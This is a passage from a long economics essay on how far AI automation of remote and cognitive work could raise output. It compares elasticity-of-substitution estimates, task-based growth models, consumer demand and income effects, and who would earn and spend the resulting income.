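| 10 | 0.5 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Allowing σ to change brings the extreme projections closer together. The optimistic case loses most of its gain if σ falls early, and the pessimistic case improves if firms or robots eventually get around the bottleneck. Barnett's 300-fold increase looks much less likely than a smaller but still very large one, because it requires σ to stay high over nearly the whole range, and two of the mechanisms described here would lower it.

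The order matters because the first tenfold increase determines how much of total spending later increases affect. With σ at 10, remote work makes up 80 per cent of costs by the time it has grown tenfold. With σ at 0.5, it makes up only 5 per cent, so even a very high elasticity from then on starts from a small share. Researchers could therefore improve these projections most by studying the first tenfold increase, which is also the part they can hope to observe soonest.

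## Models in which automation spreads over time

Barnett's calculation compares an economy before AI takes over remote work with the same economy afterwards. Task-based models follow the change year by year, as machines take over more of the tasks people used to do. The best-known of these models put σ well below 1, but their growth projections range from slightly above today's 2 per cent a year to explosive growth within a few decades.

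### How the boundary moves

These models share a basic structure. Output comes from a CES function of many tasks,

Y = [Σ a_i·y_i^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where y_i is the amount of task i and a_i is its weight. The tasks are complements, but within each task machines and people are perfect substitutes:

y_i = m_i·K_i + h_i·L_i

K_i and L_i are the numbers of machines and people working on task i, and m_i and h_i are how much one machine and one person can do. One machine replaces m_i/h_i people, so a firm automates the task when a machine costs less than those people's wages. As machines improve or get cheaper, firms automate more tasks.

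In such a model, σ describes only how well one task replaces another, but it still affects how much automation raises output. Suppose that people start out doing every task equally well, and that machines then take over a share β of the tasks with unlimited productivity. If everyone they displace moves to the remaining tasks, output rises to (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ)) times its starting level.

| σ | β = 34% | β = 50% | β = 90% | β = 99% |
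|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 5.3 | 16 | 10,000 | 100 million |

The first column repeats the output ceilings for remote work when everyone changes jobs. These ceilings hold only while β is fixed. As β approaches 100 per cent, output can rise without limit even at σ = 0, because the same people concentrate on ever fewer tasks.

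The same formula implies that if machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, output per person grows by about x/(1 − σ) a year, plus any improvement in people's own productivity. If x is 2 per cent, automation adds 2 per cent a year at σ = 0, 2.9 per cent at σ = 0.3 and 4 per cent at σ = 0.5. Doubling x doubles this contribution at any σ, while raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases it by only two fifths. When the number of machines is finite, the formula holds only if they also improve or multiply fast enough to keep labour's share of income steady.

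### Growth if history continues

Jones and Tonetti estimate x from American history. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. In private business the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

A firm automates a task when machines and people cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth not explained by increases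 in capital and labour.

The projections for the future add a feedback loop. Part of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. The improved machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output again. The projections keep the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.3 and vary the speed at which machines improve.

If machines keep improving at the historical rate for private business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

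Infinite income is a sign that the model leaves out physical limits such as land and energy. The simulation starts in 2020, but the American economy has since grown much more slowly than 4.2 per cent a year per person, so it is safer to date the explosion to about 40 years after machines in general begin to improve as fast as computers.

Jones and Tonetti also vary how complete automation eventually becomes. In one version, machines can do everything, and growth explodes. In another, about 3 per cent of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If machines improve at the historical rate, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Economists might therefore be unable to tell, even from several decades of data, whether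 the last few tasks will ever be automated, although the long-run outcome depends on it.

### Speed compared with elasticity

Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the feedback loop in a number they call Φ. If total output were permanently one per cent higher, the extra research it paid for would eventually raise output per person by Φ per cent. When Φ is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the one before, and growth settles at a steady rate. When Φ is above 1, each round adds more and growth explodes. They approximate it as

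Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)] / 3%

The 0.5 per cent is how much they assume people themselves improve each year, and the 3 per cent is the initial growth of total output. They start x at 1.7 per cent for private business and 4 per cent for computers. Putting other values of σ into the formula gives the following.

| σ | Φ at the private-business pace | Φ at the computer-industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.50 |
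| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

At the faster pace, growth explodes at any σ, even if no task can replace any other. At the slower pace, it explodes only if σ exceeds about 0.32, just above the baseline of 0.3. Refitting the whole model to history at each σ would change these figures somewhat, but probably not the contrast between the columns.

The slow scenario is less reassuring than its growth of 2.5 per cent in 2075 suggests, because the full calibration gives a Φ of 0.95, which is close to 1. Long-run growth in income per person is then Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth. If population grows by 1 per cent a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19 per cent a year, although only after a very long transition. At a Φ of 0.9, it would eventually grow by 9 per cent a year.

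Growth in the fast scenario reaches 13 per cent in the slides for Jones's May 2026 talk, compared with just under 10 per cent in the March paper. A July post on the blog Bayesian Investor dates the 13 per cent to 2040 and gives the elasticity as 0.2 in the version of the work it discusses. Other inputs must have changed as well, but fast growth evidently did not require a higher σ.

The speed of automation is also the less certain of the two measurements. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve from 3.6 to 2.2 percentage points a year. Halving the automation rate obtained from ChatGPT reduces it to 0.1. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called their reliance on ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. In that version, the estimated income gain by 2060 was 19 per cent rather than 13.

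### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues project only to 2030 and use a σ of 0.5. They divide workers into cognitive occupations, which AI affects directly, and all others. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity on each task, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how many new human tasks appear. Displaced workers must search for other jobs, and some remain unemployed for a time.

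GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent above its path without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent in the substantial one and 32 per cent in the extreme one. The largest gain is 20 times the smallest, although σ is the same in both. Almost all the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027.

In the extreme scenario, by 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP is growing by 15 per cent a year. Barnett's pessimistic case, which has the same σ, averages 6.6 per cent a year over a decade. The two results are compatible, since 15 per cent is the growth rate at a moment when AI is spreading very fast, and the total gain in output by then is still far smaller than the 90 per cent that Barnett's case reaches over the decade. An elasticity below 1 limits how far output can eventually rise for a given set of automated tasks, but growth can still be fast while that set is expanding.

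Who gains depends on who can do the work that AI cannot. Cognitive workers' wages end up 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI. Other workers' wages end up 34 per cent higher, because the work that AI cannot do has become scarcer relative to everything else. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the three scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults how capable AI will become, how widely people will use it and how much it will raise productivity. The median answers produce results close to those of the substantial scenario. This shows what the public expects, but it is weak evidence about what AI will do.

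Faster research adds well under one per cent to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario, because physical tasks slow research and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably a lower bound, because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason their projections stop at 2030.

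### When physical work stays scarce

The division of work between people and machines can also stop changing. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do virtually, and a physical sector. AI easily replaces people in the intelligence sector, but machines replace them much less easily in the physical sector. People can move freely between the two sectors.

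This division is close to Barnett's. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they require, because somebody has to be there.

Kording and Marinescu treat the outputs of the two sectors as complements. In education, for example, AI might write much better teaching materials, but a teacher still has to use them with a class, so further improvements in the materials eventually make little difference. They call this intelligence saturation, and it works the same way as the output ceiling in Barnett's pessimistic case.

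They borrow Oberfield and Raval's estimate for capital and labour in manufacturing as the elasticity between the sectors, so it has the same weakness as the other borrowed values. Their more direct evidence for saturation includes findings that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful and that additional researchers contribute less and less to science. The first finding compares individuals in an economy where intelligence is still expensive, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if intelligence became almost free. The second is more relevant, but it may only mean that the easier discoveries came first.

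Speed still affects wages during the transition. If the stock of AI stays fixed while AI takes over more of the intelligence sector, wages rise and then fall as people crowd into physical work. If the stock doubles every six months, output grows fast enough for wages to rise throughout the transition, and they level off some time after AI has taken over the whole sector.

Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario overcomes a low σ by automating more tasks, but Kording and Marinescu's intelligence sector eventually has no tasks left to automate. The elasticity between the sectors then determines the outcome, as it does in Barnett's projection. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that technology might get around this limit by gradually turning physical tasks into virtual ones. Better robots would be another way around it.

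### Compute as the driver of automation

In Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model, automation depends on computing power. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. Developers use part of the resulting computing power to train AI systems and the rest to run them. AI takes over no additional tasks until training passes a certain amount. After that, every tenfold increase in training adds the same share of tasks until AI can do all of them. The extra output then pays for more computing power.

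GATE combines tasks in a CES function with a fixed negative ρ, so any tasks that still need people limit output. By default, people can move to the remaining tasks without delay, but users can instead assume that nobody moves.

Once AI can do everything, ρ stops limiting growth in this way. If people are by then a negligible part of the workforce, doubling the number of AI workers on every task doubles total effective labour, whether ρ is −1 or −10. Other factors then limit growth, because output also needs buildings and equipment, rapid expansion of chip production gets steeply more expensive, and the model includes a physical maximum for computation. Users can also add land or natural resources. With a weight of 0.05 on these, for instance, doubling both labour and capital would multiply output by 1.93 instead of 2.

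The default path therefore leads to full automation despite the low elasticity. The date depends heavily on how much computing power full automation requires, which nobody can measure yet.

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub objected to the model's fixed ρ. AI that now helps experienced staff by taking over routine work might later supervise or replace them, so the relationship between people and AI would change during the period the model covers. Golub thought many of the qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed greatly between parts of the economy. The objection is strongest for the years in which people and AI share the work, since ρ matters much less once AI can do all of it.

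Golub also questioned the assumption that a single planner chooses all investment to make a typical household as well off as possible. AI companies gain only part of the benefit of their discoveries and bear only part of the risk, so they could invest too little or too much. The documentation now includes an optional setting that weakens the incentive to do research. Golub also pointed out that the model omits new human tasks, which are harder to add. If people kept inventing work that AI could not yet do, full automation would arrive later than the model implies, or not at all.

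### If AI could do every task

*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can eventually do everything a person can. Optimists about AI often complain that economists get modest results by ruling this out. In the model, for each kind of work, some finite amount of computing power can eventually replace a person. This includes physical work, for which AI controls machines. The model also assumes that computing power grows without limit.

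Restrepo uses a general production function with constant returns to scale, without assuming a CES form or a value for σ, and distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests food, energy, logistics, science and security as examples. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming ever more valuable. Possible examples are literature, hospitality and the work of judges.

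Every bottleneck eventually gets automated, because work that only people supplied would stay roughly fixed while everything AI produced kept expanding. At some point, using some computing power on the bottleneck would be worth more than using it anywhere else. People may keep doing supplementary work, but this work doesn't hold back growth. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as computing power.

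Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck is broader than the usual idea of a weak link. In a CES function with any finite σ, work that stays fixed while other work expands becomes more valuable without limit relative to the rest, so all work is a bottleneck by this definition, even when σ is 2. σ determines how quickly the relative price of the scarce work rises. The price rises a thousandfold when other work expands about 32-fold if σ is 0.5, but only when it expands a millionfold if σ is 2. A low σ holds output down while AI can't do the scarce work, but it therefore also gives firms the strongest reason to automate that work as soon as AI can.

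People still earn wages in this economy, because hiring someone saves the computing power that would otherwise do the job. But the amount saved stops growing while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo describes only where the economy ends up, so it is unclear how long this would take. Some of the figures he cites allow a rough calculation. If a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, eight billion brains perform between 80,000 and 8 million times as many as the 10^21 that he gives for all of today's computers. Computing power that doubled every year would catch up in 16 to 23 years. With Barnett's figure of 10^14 operations a second for a digital worker, it would take less than ten years. The 10^21 figure is out of date, because on Barnett's figures 250,000 H100 chips would supply that much.

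Restrepo's result depends on the assumption that AI can do all bottleneck work at a finite cost. Critics have pointed out that it also leaves open who would want to buy so much output.

### Whether weak links will persist

Economists do not always assume away general AI. Restrepo's paper does not, nor does GATE, and Jones and Tonetti include a case in which machines can do everything. The complaint that they do fits Korinek and colleagues and Kording and Marinescu better, because their results depend on physical work remaining hard to automate. That seems a reasonable simplification for a forecast to 2030, but it becomes harder to defend over several decades.

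The remaining dispute is about speed, and the main argument for a slow transition is historical. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine and the internet. Conversable Economist, summarizing Jones's case, points out that all those inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2 per cent. AI could be the next such invention. Organisations and laws also take time to change, and AI cannot create land.

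Jones gives two examples of weak links that lasted longer than people expected. Self-driving cars performed well in a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but more than 20 years later they are still replacing drivers only gradually. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and their pay is higher, because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones nevertheless expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He argues that the large gains come late because growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

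The post on Bayesian Investor replies that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. This is a good objection to extrapolating their historical automation rate, because software that had to be built separately for each task, such as the software for driving cars or reading scans, would spread slowly.

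But the blogger goes further, predicting that robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The evidence is mostly the rapid rise in the length of computer-based tasks that AI can complete, plus some demonstrations of robot dexterity, and extending the trend to physical work is a guess.

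According to the formula for the moving boundary, growth of 30 per cent a year would require machines to take over about 21 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year if σ is 0.3 and labour's share of income is steady. That is roughly 12 times the historical rate. If σ is 0.5, the figure is still about 15 per cent. Disagreement over the elasticity can therefore account for only a small part of the gap between the blogger's forecast and Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario.

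The post also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is true of the elasticity between human and machine tasks. But if energy or land became the scarce input, how far growth could continue would depend on how well other inputs could replace it. That is also an elasticity of substitution, and the evidence on labour would be little help in estimating it.

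*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes a different criticism of Jones and Tonetti's model, that nothing in it is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, although companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whatever was holding them back. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up its own development.

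The point about aiming research is weaker than it seems, because high wages have always encouraged inventors to automate expensive human work, and the historical rate already includes the results. AI that improves research itself would be a bigger change. Jones and Tonetti assume that discoveries get harder to make as knowledge accumulates, and they represent this with a parameter of −2. Coey suggests that AI could raise it by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Raising it to −1.5 and keeping everything else the same, including σ, would increase Φ in the slow scenario from 0.95 to 1.14, enough to turn steady growth into an eventual explosion.

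Coey also proposes adding digital workers as a separate input. In a model where machines and people are already perfect substitutes within each task, this would matter only if digital workers could do tasks that other machines could not, or if they could grow in number faster than other machines. Both are plausible for remote work, but unlikely for the remaining physical tasks until there are enough capable robots.

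## What the projected output would consist of and who would buy it

Barnett's projection gives output as a single number, but the cost-share rule also shows what people would be paying for. In the table below, remote work starts at 34 per cent of costs, the amount of remote work grows a thousandfold, and nobody changes jobs. Output and the relative price of remote work both start at 1.

| σ | Output | Remote work's share of costs | Price of remote work relative to non-remote work |
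|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.05% | 1/1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 4.9% | 1/10,000 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 34% | 1/1,000 |
| 2 | 130 | 94% | 1/32 |
| 10 | 303 | 99.6% | 1/2 |

At σ = 10, almost all spending goes to remote work. Households have a thousand times as much of everything that people or AI can make on a computer, such as software, films, legal advice and video lessons, but no more cooking, nursing or building work than before. Yet the relative price of remote work has only halved. If an hour of remote work and an hour of gardening cost the same today, a household with a thousand times as much remote work would still give up an hour of gardening for two more hours of remote work. The 303-fold increase in output depends on people valuing digital goods that highly.

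At σ = 0.5, people would use just as much remote work, but it would be nearly free, and they would spend almost all their money on work that somebody has to do in person. They would use digital goods much as people in rich countries use tap water, in large amounts and rarely thinking about the price.

These are shares of work, not of finished goods. If the design of a new house were free, the house would still cost a lot, and nearly all of that cost would count as non-remote work.

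### Firms' choices and consumers' choices

Because the formula has only one output, its σ combines substitution by firms with substitution by consumers. Even if firms can easily manage without offices, people still have to want what those firms then produce. In the Epoch AI projection, the pessimistic value of 0.5 describes how households choose food, while the optimistic value rests mainly on how employers coped with the pandemic, so the two are not really a low and a high estimate of the same thing.

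*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, shows how much consumer demand can matter. It divides goods into formal-sector goods, where AI gets cheaper, and informal services. One version sets consumers' elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.44. Cheaper AI raises formal output and household income, and households then want more informal services. The price of those services rises sharply, wages rise, and formal employment does not recover despite the higher formal output.

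*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response to Restrepo's model of an economy in which AI can do all work, makes a related criticism. Restrepo's production function turns work into goods and services, and then turns those into consumers' welfare, so it contains a utility function. Constant returns to scale may be reasonable for the first step, since two identical bakeries make twice as many loaves as one. They are doubtful for the second step, because people who can afford twice as much of everything usually want a different mix. Barnett's formula also assumes constant returns to scale.

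The assumption of constant returns implies that people divide their budgets the same way as they get richer. They could get less satisfaction from each further increase in goods and still buy exactly what a CES function predicts. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that budgets do change as people get richer, with spending moving towards things like health care, entertainment and education. They also suggest that once people have met their basic needs, some will want creative or interesting work for its own sake, which full automation would take away unless AI could offer something in its place.

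Thompson and colleagues' other objections to Restrepo mostly concern supply. Rare-earth minerals could limit growth even if AI did all the work. Restrepo also takes the growth of computing power as given, although improvements in chip performance per dollar have slowed, and many tasks would cost far more to do with AI than with people. They think computing power might therefore stop growing before AI had taken over the work. The rapid recent fall in the cost of AI performance makes this less of a worry for remote work than for tasks that also need expensive machines.

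### Budgets that change with income

Economists call preferences homothetic if budget shares depend on relative prices and not on income. If prices stayed the same, a household with homothetic preferences that spent 10 per cent of its income on food would still spend 10 per cent after its income grew, but real households change their budget shares as they get richer.

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, use a version of the CES function that allows for this:

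Σ Ω_i^(1/σ) · (C_i / C^(ε_i))^((σ − 1)/σ) = 1

C_i is the quantity of good i, Ω_i is its weight, and C is an index of how well off the household is. The new parameter, ε_i, sets how demand for the good responds to income. If every ε_i is 1, the equation reduces to an ordinary CES function. Otherwise, for two goods with prices p_i and p_j, the budget shares w_i and w_j follow

ln(w_i/w_j) = (1 − σ)·ln(p_i/p_j) + (1 − σ)(ε_i − ε_j)·ln C + constant

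The first term is the effect of prices and the second is the effect of income. The formula Barnett uses has only the first.

Comin and colleagues fit this to quarterly spending by American households between 1999 and 2010. When total spending rises by 10 per cent and prices stay the same, the average household buys 3.7 per cent more food to eat at home, 8.3 per cent more manufactured goods and 12 per cent more services. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution among the three is between 0.20 and 0.33. Their estimate from data on 39 countries since the Second World War is 0.57, and it ranges from 0.25 to 0.63 when they vary the sample and the controls for trade.

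They then ask what moved workers between sectors within those countries. Income effects account for 98 per cent of the predicted change in farm employment relative to manufacturing, and at least 73 per cent for service employment. Other economists give prices a bigger role. Timo Boppart, for example, found that income and prices contributed about equally to the growth of services in the United States. Economists agree more about the move out of farming, at least before 1950. *Economic Geography and Structural Change* (2024) cites work by Dennis and İşcan in which income effects explain most of that move in the United States from 1800 to 1950.

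None of these estimates of σ is above 1, which is further evidence against a value of 10. But the categories do not separate digital from in-person goods. Services include television subscriptions as well as rent and hospital care. Americans bought relatively more services even as services became relatively expensive, which *Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level* attributes largely to how varied services are. A single category of digital goods would probably be just as varied.

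We can still use the estimates to see how much income effects might change the pessimistic projection. Suppose σ is 0.5, digital goods start at 34 per cent of spending, and the two kinds of goods differ in ε by a factor of 1.65, as services and manufactured goods do in the American data. We can value unlimited digital goods by the percentage increase in all goods, digital and in-person, that would make the household equally well off. With homothetic preferences, that increase is 52 per cent, the same as the output ceiling. It is 44 per cent if people want relatively fewer digital goods as they get richer, and 67 per cent if they want relatively more. Income effects of this size matter, but less than the choice between σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.75.

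Income effects could matter more over a 300-fold rise in income if they do not fade as households get richer. In a common alternative to the formula above, households first buy a fixed amount of some basic good and then divide the rest of their income among goods. *New Demand Economics* (Wen, Yin and Wen, 2026) uses preferences of this kind. If the basic purchases take half of a household's income, they take a quarter once income has doubled and less than 0.2 per cent once it has risen 300-fold, after which budget shares hardly depend on income. A CES function would then describe rich households fairly well. But Comin and colleagues find that income effects are about as strong among richer households and countries as among poorer ones, which suggests that they do not fade so quickly.

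### An example with a limit on digital goods

A small example shows what happens if digital goods can only ever add a limited amount to people's lives. Let P be the quantity of in-person goods and D the quantity of digital goods, both starting at 1, and let a household's utility be

U = ln P + 0.515(1 − 1/D)

P and D both start at 1, so their marginal utilities, 1/P and 0.515/D², start at 1 and 0.515. Prices are proportional to marginal utilities, so digital goods start with 0.515/1.515 of spending, or 34 per cent. When utility is a sum of separate terms, as it is here, σ is 1 divided by a weighted average of the percentages by which each good's marginal utility falls when its quantity rises by one per cent. Those percentages are 2 for D and 1 for P, and each is weighted by the other good's share of spending, so σ starts at 1/(2 × 0.66 + 1 × 0.34), or about 0.60.

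If D grows without limit while P stays at 1, utility rises from 0 towards 0.515. Multiplying both goods by a factor λ would instead raise it to ln λ + 0.515(1 − 1/λ), which equals 0.515 when ln λ = 0.515/λ, or λ = 1.43. Unlimited digital goods are therefore worth as much to this household as 43 per cent more of both goods. An ordinary CES function with the same starting share and starting σ gives a maximum gain of 88 per cent.

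The gain is smaller because σ falls from 0.60 towards 0.5 as digital goods become abundant, and because the household wants relatively more in-person goods as it gets richer. If the household had twice as much of everything, digital goods would fall from 34 to 20 per cent of its spending.

An economist could not detect the error from spending data. With P fixed, spending on digital goods relative to in-person goods is 0.515/D, exactly what a CES function with σ = 0.5 predicts. An economist who used that function would fit the data perfectly but estimate the gain at 52 per cent instead of the correct 43.

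But the example gets its result by assuming that digital goods are the ones people tire of faster. The opposite assumption gives a much larger gain. Suppose utility is

U = (1 − 1/P) + 1.03(1 − 1/√D)

Digital goods again start at 34 per cent of spending and σ again starts at 0.60, but now the household wants relatively more digital goods as it gets richer. Unlimited digital goods are then worth as much to it as 169 per cent more of everything. Two households that respond almost identically to a small price change today could therefore gain 43 per cent or 169 per cent from the same technology. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how spending on digital goods changes with income as well as with price. The economist Alex Imas said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there are no such data on consumers' elasticities of demand.

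### Time and competition

People might tire of digital goods partly because many of them take time to use. Someone who already watches two hours of films a day could watch at most 12 times as much, even without sleeping. The rest of a thousandfold increase in digital goods would have to consist of better films or things that need no attention, such as software that manages a pension or designs a drug.

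People's limited time could also favour digital goods. Philip Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that the main thing people give up for many pleasures is time for other pleasures. People spend more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more. Some people might skip even free theatre if digital entertainment became good enough.

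Other goods are valuable mainly because they help people beat someone else. The Forethought essay calls these contest goods. Its examples include legal services, marketing and cybersecurity, which are all largely remote work. If both sides in a lawsuit get a thousand times as much legal research, neither is necessarily closer to winning. But each still has to pay for it, because the side that did without would lose.

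In the simplest case, each buyer cares only about their share of the total. Doubling everyone's supply then halves the value of each unit, and total spending stays the same. Spending behaves the same way at σ = 1, where the formula gives a 10.5-fold rise in output for a thousandfold rise in remote work. If all remote work were of this kind, people would be no better off. Only part of it is, but a high and steady share of spending going to legal or marketing work would be poor evidence that more of it makes people better off.

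Some wants may have no limit. Trammell's examples include longer life and philanthropy, since a donor who has everything may still want to help others. A few very rich people with such wants could account for much of the spending in an economy where AI produces most things.

### The Baumol effect and human services

The Baumol effect is the rise in the share of spending that goes to sectors whose productivity grows slowly. A piano teacher gives about as many lessons a day as one did a century ago, but has to earn enough not to leave for another job. As productivity rises elsewhere, so do wages, and lessons become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep taking lessons, lessons take up more of their budgets.

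In Barnett's formula, non-remote work is the slow sector, and the effect is strong when σ is below 1. If remote work doubles every year and σ is 0.5, output grows by 20 per cent in the first year, 11 in the second, 6 in the third and 3 in the fourth, because each doubling applies to a smaller share of spending. If σ is 2, growth speeds up from 30 per cent to 38 and then 46, because people move their spending to the sector that is getting cheaper.

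Income effects can enlarge a sector even if its productivity keeps pace with the rest. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects this to happen to the "relational sector", the goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. His examples include teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade goods. As AI makes other things cheap, people become richer and spend more of their income on relational goods and services. The Baumol effect adds to the shift because these are hard to automate without losing what makes them valuable. *What will remain for people to do* calls tastes for human-provided goods and services "preference limits" on automation.

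Part of the evidence comes from household budgets. In 2022, American households in the top fifth by income spent about 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas also describes an experiment, run with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21 per cent more. Imas takes this to mean that people see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce.

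The experiment shows that people will pay extra for something exclusive, but not everyone can have something exclusive. It is therefore better evidence about which goods the rich will compete for than about what share of the economy human services will take up. The household figures also cover only a fourfold difference in spending between families, while the optimistic projection is a rise of about 300-fold.

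Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators pay to see. When customers similarly want a person to provide a remote service, as with families who want a human tutor, that work belongs with the scarce input even though it can be done remotely.

Trammell doubts that such tastes will dominate spending in the long run. In a reply to Imas, he points out that the rich have probably spent relatively more on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending. According to the Forethought essay, the arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1 per cent of American GDP. Imas has in mind a much wider group of jobs, held by nearly 50 million Americans. But people now pay nurses and teachers mostly for work that no machine can yet do, and nobody knows how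 much people would pay for the human part alone.

### Who would have the income

If we assume that every worker, human or AI, earns their marginal product, we can also use the formula to work out who could afford the output. In the optimistic case of a thousandfold increase in remote work at σ = 10, people doing non-remote work earn 1.17 times today's total output, up from 0.66. Human remote workers, who then do one thousandth of remote work, earn 0.30 times today's output, down from 0.34. People's total earnings rise by 47 per cent, but they make up only about half a per cent of output, which has grown 303-fold. The owners of AI receive the rest, unless governments tax it and pass it on.

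At σ = 0.5, by contrast, nearly all income goes to people doing in-person work, and the owners of AI get about 0.05 per cent. Former remote workers earn almost nothing unless they change jobs. The worry that too few people could afford the output therefore applies mainly to the projection in which output grows most.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and no more. When machines take over fishing and harvesting, the workers lose their income, so the island's demand falls to 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

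The formal version divides income between workers, who spend 90 per cent of each extra dollar, and owners, who spend 20 per cent. Everyone also does some spending that does not depend on income. This fixed spending starts at 38, when labour receives 60 per cent of income and output is 100. AI then cuts labour's share to 5 per cent, and lower prices raise fixed spending only to 40, because people have little use for more. Total spending falls to 52, and output falls with it.

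Imas considers such a fall unlikely, partly because labour's share would have to collapse. In this example, however, no collapse is needed, since with fixed spending at 40, output is below 100 as soon as labour's share drops below 57 per cent. Output falls mainly because owners neither spend nor invest their extra income. In another case Imas works through, investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than half to keep output from falling.

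Investment on that scale would be extraordinary, but so would the returns. In the interview, Patel called it crazy to imagine that nobody would want to build more data centres in an economy with AI this capable. Imas agreed that the economy would shrink only under very implausible conditions. Owners could therefore buy much of the output themselves for some time, as chips, power stations and research. That would keep demand up without giving consumers much, and it would last only while the owners expected someone to want what the new equipment produced.

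Governments could also spread the income. Imas favours a public fund that owns shares in companies and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does with its oil revenue. Thompson and colleagues warn that if the wealth of AI's owners gave them overwhelming political power, workers' pay might no longer match their marginal product, and people might then need such transfers to maintain their welfare. Even a perfectly equal distribution would not determine what people wanted to buy, but it would give the preferences of ordinary households more weight than those of a few owners.

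### How demand could keep growing

The main reply to arguments about satiation is that people keep inventing new things to want. The Forethought essay gives the example of an imaginary economist in Mongolia in the year 1000. People would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, so the economist might have predicted that they would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

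The essay's mathematics shows how much depends on this. Let K be the quantity of goods that machines make and L the quantity of goods that need a person, with L fixed at 1 and utility equal to

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Goods that need a person take 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. If the first term is instead N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N is the range of goods that people have invented, and N grows in proportion to K, the share for goods that need a person is 9 per cent when both are 10 and 1 per cent when both are 100.

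Soft drinks are an example of the same thing on a smaller scale. The original Coca-Cola made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth now. Companies developed hundreds of other drinks. If the only alternative had been more and more of one other drink, people would have tired of it and Coca-Cola might have kept its share.

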